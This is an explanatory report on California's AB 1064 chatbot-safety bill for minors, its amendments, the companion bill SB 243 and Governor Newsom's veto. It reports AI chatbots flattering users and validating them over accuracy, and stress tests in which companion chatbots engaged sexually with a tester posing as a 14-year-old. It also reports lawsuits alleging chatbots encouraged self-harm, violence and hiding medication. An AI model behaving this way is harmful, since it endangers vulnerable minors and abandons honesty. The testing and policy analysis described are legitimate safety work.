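# California's AB 1064 (the LEAD for Kids Act) and Governor Newsom's veto

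## What the bill would have done and how it passed

Assembly Bill 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, was a California bill written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda. Its final version would have prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of a list of harmful behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13, writing that it might unintentionally ban minors from using such tools. The same day, he signed a milder bill on the same subject, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243.

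A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a humanlike way and can sustain a relationship with its user. One such chatbot, Replika, had more than 30 million users in 2025 and gives each user a character that develops a personality and memories over time. On Character.AI, people talk with chatbots, mostly created by other users, that play celebrities or characters from films and books, or help with essays and mental health. In its April analysis, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited a Washington Post finding that the average user of Character.AI's app spent 93 minutes a day talking to a chatbot, 18 minutes more than the average user spent on TikTok.

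AB 1064's definition of companion chatbots could also cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because it depended mainly on how a system behaves toward its user. A chatbot that helps with homework can also remember a teenager's troubles and ask about them. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis that Assembly staff updated after the veto, states that the definition included general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained humanlike relationships. Its example is the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, used before his suicide.

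### From a standards board to a single prohibition

The bill that Bauer-Kahan introduced on February 20, 2025 was much larger than the one Newsom vetoed. Its lead sponsor, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025), was Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's digital well-being. (In California a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it.)

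The introduced text, which appears in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1064 Compare Versions* (2025), would have created a nine-member LEAD for Kids Standards Board inside a state agency. The governor would have appointed five members, the Speaker of the Assembly two and the Senate Committee on Rules two. By January 1, 2027, the board would have had to write rules for "covered products", meaning AI systems that children were meant to use or were highly likely to use. The rules would have sorted these products into four risk levels by weighing foreseeable harms against expected benefits. AI that assesses or disciplines pupils would have been high-risk and needed evaluation before and after release. Developers would have had to take reasonable steps to keep children away from products in the highest level, which was prohibited. That level included companion chatbots likely to create an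 ongoing emotional attachment or to manipulate a child's behavior in harmful ways, and AI that detects children's emotions or gives them social scores.

Every developer of a covered product would also have had to register it, label it, report harmful incidents within 30 days and submit to independent audits. Training a product on a child's personal information would have required a parent's written consent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the scheme as modeled on the European Union's AI Act, which also has four risk levels and bans systems in the highest level.

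Amendments on April 10 moved the deadlines back a year and rewrote the clause on chatbots. A companion chatbot now fell into the prohibited level if it could "foreseeably" attempt to give a child mental health therapy, cause a harmful ongoing emotional attachment or manipulate the child into harmful behavior. The two sides later fought over this test of foreseeable capability, which the amendments first applied to companion chatbots.

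By May 23 the board, the risk levels, the registry and the audits had gone. Common Sense Media and Fairplay, another children's advocacy group, put the narrowing down to the state's budget problems. The May version wrote its prohibitions straight into the statute. As the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) set out in its own *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*, it kept the term "covered product" and gave it two branches:

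- companion chatbots that could foreseeably do one of the three things on the April list;
- AI systems that collect children's biometric data (with an exception for confirming identity with a parent's consent), give children social scores, assess their emotional state outside medical settings, or scrape images of their faces without a parent's consent.

The bill would have barred developers from producing such a product for use by or on children, and businesses and agencies from deploying one for that purpose. If the product was for adults, they would have had to take reasonable steps to keep children from using it. The bill would also have limited training with children's data and protected whistleblowers.

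The Assembly passed this version on June 2. A day later, the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media (2025), announced that the bill "would ban AI companions for minors". That wording is awkward because opponents later called the bill a ban, but it describes the May text, which barred minors from any chatbot that could cause a harmful emotional attachment. The final text does not include that test.

The last large change came on September 5, five days before the Senate voted. The Senate Rules Committee (2025), in a floor analysis also titled *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*, recorded that the amendments removed the covered products, the restriction on training data and the whistleblower protections. The amendments kept a prohibition on companion chatbots but redefined the term. The drafting shows some haste, since the enrolled bill, the final text sent to the governor, still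 defines "personal information" but doesn't use the phrase in any other provision.

### What the enrolled bill required

The operative part of the enrolled bill is short, and AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces it in full. It applied to operators, meaning any person, company or public agency that makes a companion chatbot available to users. A companion chatbot, for this purpose, was a generative AI system with a natural language interface that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by doing "all of the following":

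- retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalize the interaction and keep the user engaged;
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A chatbot had to have all three features to meet the definition. One with a long memory that never raised the subject of feelings unprompted would have fallen outside it, as would one that asked about feelings but forgot the answers. Operators could therefore have avoided the law without turning minors away by removing one of the features from the version that minors use. It is less clear how easy that would have been. A company can switch off memory more easily than it can train a model not to ask about feelings unprompted. Assembly staff wrote that the definition drew on a recent New York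 law for uniformity between states.

The bill would have exempted customer service systems, systems that a business uses only internally, and any system "solely designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. The word "solely" probably excludes ChatGPT and its competitors from the last exemption, since their makers offer them for many other purposes.

Once a chatbot met the definition, an operator could not make it available to a child unless it was not foreseeably capable of any of these six behaviors:

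1. encouraging the child toward self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, disordered eating, or the use of drugs or alcohol;
2. offering mental health therapy that no licensed or credentialed professional directly supervises, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or an appropriate adult;
3. encouraging the child to harm others or to take part in illegal activity, including the creation of child sexual abuse material;
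4. engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child;
5. putting validation of what the user believes or wants ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
6. optimizing for engagement in a way that overrides the guardrails against the first five.

The fifth item defines sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to validate users at the expense of accuracy or safety. Assembly staff summarized it as "excessive sycophancy", but the word "excessive" is not in the bill. As written, a chatbot would meet this definition if it were foreseeably capable of putting a child's preferences ahead of the facts.

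The attorney general would not have had to prove that a chatbot had encouraged any child to self-harm, only that the operator could have foreseen that it might. Sensible precautions would not have excused an operator if the remaining failures were still foreseeable. By contrast, a company can meet a duty to take reasonable measures even when its chatbot produces a harmful output.

The bill does not define "foreseeably capable", so it leaves open how likely a failure must be to count as foreseeable. With the standards board gone, no agency had the job of working out the details, and the question would have gone to the courts. A court could have read the phrase modestly, as covering only failures that a careful company would expect, or strictly, as covering any failure a company knows to be possible. The findings at the head of the bill lean toward the strict reading. The Legislature found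 that research and industry statements have confirmed that safety measures work less well in long conversations, and an operator that had read this could hardly call such a lapse unforeseeable.

The prohibition would have protected California residents under 18. Until January 1, 2027, a user would have counted as a child only if the operator had actual knowledge that the user was one. From that date, every user would have counted as a child unless the operator had "reasonably determined" that the user was an adult. In practice, the later rule would have required some form of age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor. Bauer-Kahan's bill took the two-stage rule from SB 976, a 2024 California law against addictive social media feeds for minors. The Senate Rules Committee noted in September 2025 that SB 976 was in litigation and under an injunction.

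The attorney general could have enforced the act by suing for a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation, along with court orders and legal fees. That figure was in the bill from February and survived every amendment, but the enrolled text does not specify whether an unsafe chatbot available to many children counts as one violation or many. The act also included a private right of action, which would have let a child who had suffered actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, sue for actual and punitive damages and legal fees. The Department of Justice estimated that enforcement would cost the state about $500,000 or less, including one deputy attorney general, one legal secretary and $100,000 for expert consultants.

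### The votes and the missing override

The bill passed every vote by a wide margin. Three Assembly committees approved it with three votes against in each, and the full Assembly passed it 59–12 on June 2. The Senate passed the narrowed version 31–6 on September 10. The Assembly then had to vote on the Senate's changes, which it approved 60–8 on September 11. Three members who had voted no in June (Castillo, Dixon and Sanchez) voted yes the second time.

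Overriding a governor's veto in California takes two thirds of each house, or 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. AB 1064 passed both houses with more votes than that in September, but the legislature did not attempt an override. The action history in FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) lists the veto as pending before the Assembly from October 13 and the bill as "stricken from file" on January 22, 2026, with no override vote in between. The September margins are weak evidence of how an override would have gone, because voting for a bill is politically easier than voting to override a governor.

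### SB 243, the bill that Newsom signed

Padilla's bill, SB 243, reached the governor in the same week. Its final votes were 59–1 in the Assembly on September 10 and 33–3 in the Senate on September 11, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Bloomberg Government's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025) reported that the Assembly also finished with AB 1064 on September 11. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan do not seem to have treated their bills as rivals. Padilla voted for AB 1064 on the Senate floor, and Bauer-Kahan voted for SB 243 in the Assembly Judiciary Committee. Nothing in SB 243 prevented the governor from signing both, since its duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

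SB 243 has the wider definition of the two. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). A system with these capabilities qualifies even if it never asks users about their feelings. The law exempts customer service and productivity bots, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship with the user.

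What the law asks of operators is lighter. They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, and warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. They may not let a chatbot talk with anyone unless they maintain, and publish, a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users whom the operator knows to be minors there are three further duties:

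- disclosing that they are talking to an AI;
- reminding them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- taking reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

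The July 3 draft, which Assembly staff summarized in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), went further. It required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as gambling machines do, and from encouraging ever more use. It gave the three-hour reminder to all users, including adults, and required regular audits by an independent third party. Operators would also have had to report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The September 4 text contained none of these provisions. In the analysis of that later version, also titled *Senate Third Reading* (California Legislature, 2025), staff acknowledged that the bill had lost some support because of the newest amendments.

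Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group that had backed SB 243, withdrew its support on September 7. In a letter to Padilla, *SB 243* (2025), the group's executive director, Sacha Haworth, objected to the weaker notices and safeguards, the exemptions for games and speakers, the loss of the audits and the wait until 2027 for reports. She called the remaining bill "little more than value signaling". She also complained that the protections for minors now depended on an operator's actual knowledge of a user's age, which companies can easily avoid having. AB 1064 used the same standard, but only until the end of 2026. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew its support for SB 243, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025), and the bill's former supporters turned to AB 1064.

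The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, by contrast dropped its opposition to SB 243 and supported the bill after it was amended. CalMatters (2025) reported the group's reason, which was that the bill would protect children without "an overbroad ban on AI products". The group continued to oppose AB 1064.

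## The case for the bill

Supporters of AB 1064 held that companion chatbots could hurt children badly enough that companies should have to make them safe before offering them to minors. In the letters, fact sheets and press releases of 2025, the argument has five steps:

1. A large share of teenagers use companion chatbots.
2. Companies design these chatbots in ways that create emotional attachment.
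3. The chatbots give dangerous responses, both in tests and in real conversations with children.
4. Warnings and reminders to take a break do not remove the danger.
5. A company should therefore have to make a chatbot safe before children use it, and not only pay damages afterwards.

Common Sense Media and its founder and chief executive, James Steyer, led the campaign for the bill. In July 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee listed six organizations in support, including the California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry. By late September nearly 70 organizations supported it, including the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch and the California Catholic Conference, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). Attorney General Rob Bonta endorsed the bill on September 12 in a statement from the California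 Attorney General's Office (2025).

On October 6, Adam Raine's parents and 153 other bereaved parents asked Newsom to sign AB 1064 and a bill on warning labels for social media, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids' Online Safety Legislation* (2025). These parents linked their children's deaths to social media or AI, so 153 is not a count of deaths connected with chatbots.

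### How many teenagers use companion chatbots

The campaign's usage figures came from a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media funded it, and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, conducted it in April and May 2025. NORC drew 719 respondents from a panel it recruits from randomly selected households and 341 from a commercial opt-in panel. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points. The questionnaire described AI companions as "like digital friends or characters" and named Character.AI and Replika as examples. Using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion counted, but using a chatbot for homework did not.

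*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported that 72% of the teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. A third used them for social purposes, such as practicing conversation (18%), emotional support (12%) or romantic interactions (8%). Robb and Mann acknowledged that some respondents may have counted ordinary use of ChatGPT despite the definition, which would inflate the totals.

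The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, gave lower figures in its July 2026 analysis of SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law. Citing a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, the committee's staff wrote that roughly half of teenagers used companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. In the NORC survey, 34% used them a few times a week or more. The two sets of figures differ most on how many teenagers have ever used a companion chatbot, where confusion over the definition would also matter most. They nearly agree on daily use, at a little over one teenager in ten.

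Supporters stretched some of the survey's results to make heavy use look like harm. In a letter that the California Legislature reprinted in its veto analysis, they wrote that about a third of teenagers use companions socially "and often find interactions as satisfying as with real friends". That sentence combines two separate results. The survey found that 31% of teenagers rated conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends, but NORC asked all the teenagers surveyed, including the 28% who had never used a companion. Supporters also wrote that a third of users had "negative experiences", and they counted confiding in a chatbot about something serious as one of them. A third of users had confided in this way, but Robb and Mann did not report whether those conversations went badly. A separate third had felt uncomfortable with something a chatbot said or did,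 most of them only once or twice.

Among users, however, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions and only 6% spent less, while 39% had used in real life social skills they practiced with a chatbot. These numbers fit poorly with Steyer's description, in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". Robb and Mann argued more carefully that when so many teenagers use a product, even a small rate of harm affects many of them.

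### Design and sycophancy

Bauer-Kahan argued that companion chatbots respond to a child's emotions to keep the child engaged, and that this makes real and artificial relationships harder to tell apart, especially for a developing brain. Common Sense Media added in its fact sheet, *LEAD for Kids Act*, that the chatbots often text or email users unprompted to draw them back. It also said that general-purpose chatbots increasingly have the same features, even when their makers do not intend them as companions.

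Much of the argument about design concerns sycophancy, which arises partly from training. Developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its responses, and people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. In its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI, Common Sense Media argued that companion apps strengthen this tendency because users keep rating responses and the company depends on users returning.

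Assembly staff cited a study by Williams and colleagues in which a chatbot encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take drugs again. The study examined models optimized for user feedback, so it shows what such training can produce but doesn't measure how often commercial products behave this way. The problem has also appeared in a commercial product. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, four days after release because the updated model flattered users and validated them inappropriately.

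Better evidence came after the veto. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026 and summarized by the Assembly committee, Cheng and colleagues found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often on average than crowdsourced human answers. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants also trusted such chatbots more and wanted to use them again, which gives companies a reason not to fix the problem. The study supports listing sycophancy among the bill's harmful behaviors, although the effects it measured are much milder than those described in the lawsuits.

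### The risk tests

Common Sense Media also tested the products, with guidance from Nina Vasan and Darja Djordjevic of Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. It published the results on April 30, 2025, in *AI Companions Decoded*, which covered Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and others. The testers also evaluated Snapchat's chatbot, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025). Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products, a stricter position than the enrolled bill's.

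On Character.AI, the testers opened accounts modeled on teenagers and adults, then tried to provoke harmful responses, including sexual misconduct, violence, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. Character.AI refused many sexual prompts from the teen accounts, and it generally answered obvious signs of self-harm with a suicide hotline or another appropriate response. But some testers found that these safeguards seemed to disappear in voice mode. In one voice conversation, a chatbot was willing to engage in sexual behavior with a tester who claimed to be 14. Another supported a supposed 14-year-old's decision to drop out of school. When a tester showed signs of mania, including hearing voices and not eating, a chatbot responded enthusiastically to the idea of a camping trip away from other people.

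The testers were looking for failures and published examples without failure rates, so their work doesn't show how often an ordinary teenager would get such responses. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, also had an interest in the outcome. The missing rates matter less under AB 1064's legal test, however, because a failure that testers can reproduce and publish is hard to call unforeseeable.

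In November 2025, a month after the veto, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions in teenagers. In another assessment, Robbie Torney, the group's senior director of AI programs, credited ChatGPT with "meaningful progress" in safety for teenagers but warned that it became less safe in long conversations. Companies could evidently improve their chatbots without AB 1064. The remaining failures were subtle, which made them harder to fix and to define in a statute.

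### The Setzer, Raine and Texas lawsuits

Three lawsuits gave supporters their best-known examples:

- Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot drew him into a sexual and romantic relationship that contributed to his death.
- Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods.
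- A Texas family sued Character.AI in December 2024 over their autistic son, who was 17. They allege that its chatbots encouraged him to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states, including Texas. By then Character.AI had barred users under 18 from its chatbots, a step it announced two weeks after Newsom's veto. The company has since gone bankrupt, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

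OpenAI's liability was still an open question in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company as of December 1. Eight state attorneys general sued it separately in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

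A lawsuit gives one side's account, and a settlement does not prove it true. Chat records can show what a chatbot wrote to a teenager, but not whether the teenager would have lived without it. Supporters did not always make clear that such claims were unproven. Their letter to legislators described what ChatGPT "allegedly" did, but Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) stated as fact that an AI system helped Adam Raine plan his suicide.

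The case for the bill can still be made without proof of causation. If the messages in the complaints are authentic, chatbots on the market encouraged minors toward self-harm or violence, which AB 1064 was meant to prevent. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about other complaints from parents, including one that a chatbot had told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and how to hide it. These reports do not show how common such conversations are.

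### Why supporters thought SB 243 was not enough

SB 243 relies heavily on telling users that they are talking to a machine. In the Character.AI tests, every chat had such a warning at the bottom, and the testers stopped noticing it. They found a second warning, behind a small arrow, only when they wrote up their results. Some chatbots also claimed to be real despite the warnings.

Disclosing that a chatbot is not a person corrects a false belief, but people can become attached to a chatbot without holding that belief. Fraser and colleagues, whom the Assembly committee quoted in 2026, wrote that users often know a chatbot is not a person and still find the relationship meaningful. If so, a reminder every three hours gives teenagers information they already have. This is a good argument against relying on reminders, although it does not prove that the attachment is harmful.

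SB 243 also requires a protocol against suicide content, but it covers fewer dangers than AB 1064 did. Its narrower rules on sexual content could leave out much of the written role-play that worried Common Sense Media. It has no specific rule against sycophancy or against encouraging disordered eating, drug use or violence. Haworth, whose group withdrew its support over the September amendments, warned that the law would give parents "a false sense of protection" and that other states might copy it.

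Common Sense Media had also backed SB 243 before the amendments (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). By late September it was calling AB 1064 the only bill on Newsom's desk that actually protected children from AI companions. Garcia, who had testified for SB 243 at several hearings, disagreed. In *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, she welcomed SB 243 as a law that finally requires companies to protect users who express suicidal thoughts. Her support weakens the claim that SB 243 did nothing, but it is compatible with Padilla and Bauer-Kahan's view that California needed both bills.

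### Safety before access

The last step of the argument is about who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete. Bonta said California could not wait for companies to put children's well-being ahead of profit, and that children should not be "test subjects". Vasan called for "preventive action rather than just reactive measures". Their reasoning is strongest for the worst outcomes, because damages cannot undo a death. It also makes some sense to put the burden on companies, which design the products and can see how they behave.

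Waiting means forgoing any good the products do, and Common Sense Media conceded that they might do some. Its Character.AI assessment lists a nonjudgmental place to talk, advice on friendships and creative role-play among the possible benefits. The group was more skeptical that chatbots relieve loneliness. It objected that one favorable study had lasted only a week, and cited a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and socialized less. That result is hard to interpret because lonely people may use chatbots more.

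Supporters replied that teenagers could get most of these benefits elsewhere. The assessment suggested that an ordinary AI assistant may be less risky to confide in than a companion app, and Bauer-Kahan's office wrote in *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* that the bill was "not going after" chatbots' benefits for learning. But AB 1064 could also apply to ordinary assistants, and Bauer-Kahan wanted it to. She told a reporter, in a story ArcaMax carried, that children should be safe from these harms with "any chatbot". This wide scope made the bill more protective, but it also meant that minors might lose access to the safer alternative if its maker decided it could not comply.

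The principle of safety before access also fits the bill's first version, which included evaluations and audits, better than the final, enrolled version. Under the latter, each operator would have judged its own chatbot, with no outside check before children used it.

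## The case against the bill and the governor's veto

The organizations that opposed AB 1064 argued that it covered too many products and set a test that companies could not meet, so companies would block minors from using those products. Newsom adopted this argument in his veto message and left out most of their others. The organizations did not defend the chatbot behavior listed in the bill.

### The industry coalition's objections

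On September 19, 2025, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Newsom to veto the bill. It wrote on behalf of a coalition with the California Chamber of Commerce, CalBroadband, the Civil Justice Association of California and TechNet, another technology trade group.

The coalition's main objection was to the definition of a companion chatbot. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) argues that most chatbots retain some context and will discuss personal matters if a user raises them. The only other feature in the definition, and the only one that could exclude many chatbots, is asking unprompted "emotion-based" questions, a term the bill does not define. The coalition reasoned that a chatbot might qualify by checking whether a user needs anything, because a desire can count as an emotion. A court would probably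 find that far-fetched. The coalition's better example was a chatbot that prompts children to keep a journal about their mental state, which mental health professionals often recommend. If it also remembered the child and kept up a personal dialogue, it could well meet the definition. Supporters could answer that such a product should be safe before children use it.

CCIA's estimate of the bill's reach grew. On September 15, CCIA warned in *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) that adolescents would lose access to "many chatbots". Four days later, the coalition wrote that the definition might cover "effectively all chatbots".

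Part of the coalition's veto request addressed wording that the Legislature had already removed. The coalition warned that a company offering a tech support chatbot to everyone would "intend" children to use it. The Senate Rules Committee recorded that the August 29 version depended on whether a product was "intended to be used by or on a child", but the September 5 amendments replaced that test. The enrolled bill also exempts chatbots designed and marketed solely for technical assistance. The coalition had probably revised an old letter, because the request's opening repeats almost word for word a coalition letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in July. The request's objections to the definition do address the final text.

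The argument about age checks was also partly out of date. The coalition wrote that some children would foreseeably lie about their age, and that companies would therefore withhold chatbots from California unless they could verify ages intrusively. Under the enrolled bill, an operator would not have been liable when a child lied successfully if it had reasonably determined that the user was an adult. But from 2027 operators would have had to make that determination for adults too, which would have somewhat reduced adults' privacy. A constitutional challenge to this requirement might have failed. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal appeals court found that NetChoice, a technology trade group, had not shown that it was likely to defeat an age-estimation rule in another California law.

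The coalition also objected to private lawsuits, which it thought would encourage lawyers to stretch the bill's vague terms. But by then CCIA had come to support SB 243, which also lets injured people sue. Its objection therefore seems to have been more to lawsuits over a duty that companies could not be sure of meeting than to private lawsuits in general.

The coalition estimated that the bill could cost the state $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. It took forecasts that AI will raise economic output by 1% to 15% and applied those percentages to California's annual tax revenue of about $266 billion, which gives the tax on everything AI might add to the state's economy. To count all of that as a loss, the coalition assumed that the bill would leave most practical uses of AI "effectively banned in California" or open to only a small fraction of their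 users. The coalition called this a worst case, but AB 1064 could not have caused it, because the bill left adults free to use any chatbot and businesses free to use AI internally.

In a more modest scenario, 2,000 AI jobs would leave California, costing up to $44 million a year. The coalition gave no reason to expect this. The bill would have protected children living in California wherever a company's employees worked, so companies could not have avoided it by moving jobs out of the state.

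The coalition made its best argument in a separate letter, which the California Legislature reprinted in its veto analysis. The coalition argued that a general-purpose model could comply only by excluding everyone under 18, because context determines whether a response encourages disordered eating or puts a child's beliefs ahead of the facts. It asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. The question about the parent is easier, since a chatbot can respond gently or suggest talking to a relative without confirming anything false. But a chatbot that says Santa is real does put a child's belief ahead of the facts, and the bill has no exception for harmless cases.

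Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that other, unnamed critics said the bill would have required factually accurate responses and made companies and regulators the judges of what is factual. That overstates the clause, because a chatbot can get a fact wrong without putting validation ahead of accuracy.

### The First Amendment

The coalition argued that minors have a constitutional right to receive information and that AB 1064 would violate it. It quoted *Erznoznik v. Jacksonville* (1975), in which the Supreme Court held that a government may keep protected material from minors only in narrow and well-defined circumstances. It also relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors, holding that video games are protected speech, as books and films are.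 Justice Scalia wrote that a state may protect children from harm but has no "free-floating power" to control which ideas reach them.

Minors appear to have much the same speech rights as adults, with the main exception that the Supreme Court lets states deny them access to sexual material that is obscene for minors, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explained. AB 1064's rule against erotic interactions would therefore have been the easiest to defend. The rule against putting validation ahead of accuracy would have been harder to defend, because it depends on what a chatbot tells a child about any subject.

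Supporters could reply that the bill regulated the design of a product rather than ideas. Bauer-Kahan described its aim as chatbots that are "safe by design". Brown also concerned games that people had written, and it does not settle whether a response that a model generates for one child has the same protection. But the design argument has failed elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against social media features that platforms know can be harmful, finding that it prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech. That preliminary ruling concerned a different kind of product and would not have bound a court in California, but it suggests that AB 1064 would have faced a serious lawsuit with an uncertain outcome.

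### Newsom's veto message

Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but objected to the bill's breadth on policy grounds. He did not mention the First Amendment, private lawsuits, age checks or tax revenue.

Newsom began with SB 243, which he had signed hours earlier, and described it as stricter than it is. He wrote that it requires operators to "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material" for younger users. The bill's text on LegiScan requires operators only to take reasonable measures, and only for users they know are minors. It also leaves out much written sexual role-play.

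Newsom also credited SB 243 with requiring protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation. That phrase comes from the section on annual reports, not from the duty to maintain a protocol. This discrepancy matters less, because the law requires operators to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, which they cannot do without some way of detecting them.

Newsom's central claim was that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He did not specify whether the problem was the definition, the foreseeability test or the combination of the two, each of which would call for a different amendment. Danny Weiss, Common Sense Media's chief advocacy officer, told Axios that supporters needed to understand the governor's concerns better. Newsom's office did not respond to Axios's questions.

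Newsom then argued that teenagers must learn to use AI safely, which includes understanding how it works and checking its output for bias and misinformation. He wrote that society cannot prepare young people for a future full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether", dropping the "may" he had used earlier. This argument counts against AB 1064 only if the bill would have taken chatbots away. A student can learn to check a chatbot's claims without using one that remembers personal details and asks about feelings.

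Finally, Newsom promised to work with legislators the following year on a bill that would build on SB 243. He signed such a bill, Adam's Law, in September 2026.

### Would a 15-year-old have lost access?

A slightly sharper version of one of the coalition's examples is a good test of the ban claim. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a general-purpose chatbot for advice on losing weight.

AB 1064 would have applied only to chatbots that met its definition, which included remembering earlier conversations, sustaining a dialogue about personal matters, and asking unprompted emotional questions. Many general-purpose chatbots remember earlier conversations, and a teenager who returns every week to talk about dieting is having an ongoing dialogue about a personal matter. Whether the chatbot asks unprompted emotional questions is less clear. One that only supplies a meal plan has not asked any, but one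 that then asks whether the teenager has been feeling lonely probably has. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by Google, Apple, Amazon and others, wrote in an op-ed that it would be hard to find an AI tool outside the definition. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that the op-ed circulated in the weeks before the final votes, so Kovacevich may have been describing an earlier definition.

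Supporters wanted the bill to cover ordinary chatbot assistants and did not deny that it could. The late amendments narrowed the bill overall, but one change made this coverage more likely. The August 29 definition covered only chatbots with a persona that offers companionship or purports to provide therapy. Ordinary assistants have no such persona, but the enrolled bill dropped that condition.

If the chatbot did qualify, it also had to be "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging disordered eating. The coalition argued that most general-purpose models would fail because they might give ordinary weight-loss tips to a user with an undisclosed eating disorder. The bill's wording is a good reply, because it prohibited encouraging a child to engage in disordered eating but did not prohibit information about nutrition. A sensible answer to the 15-year-old would not by itself have violated the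 bill.

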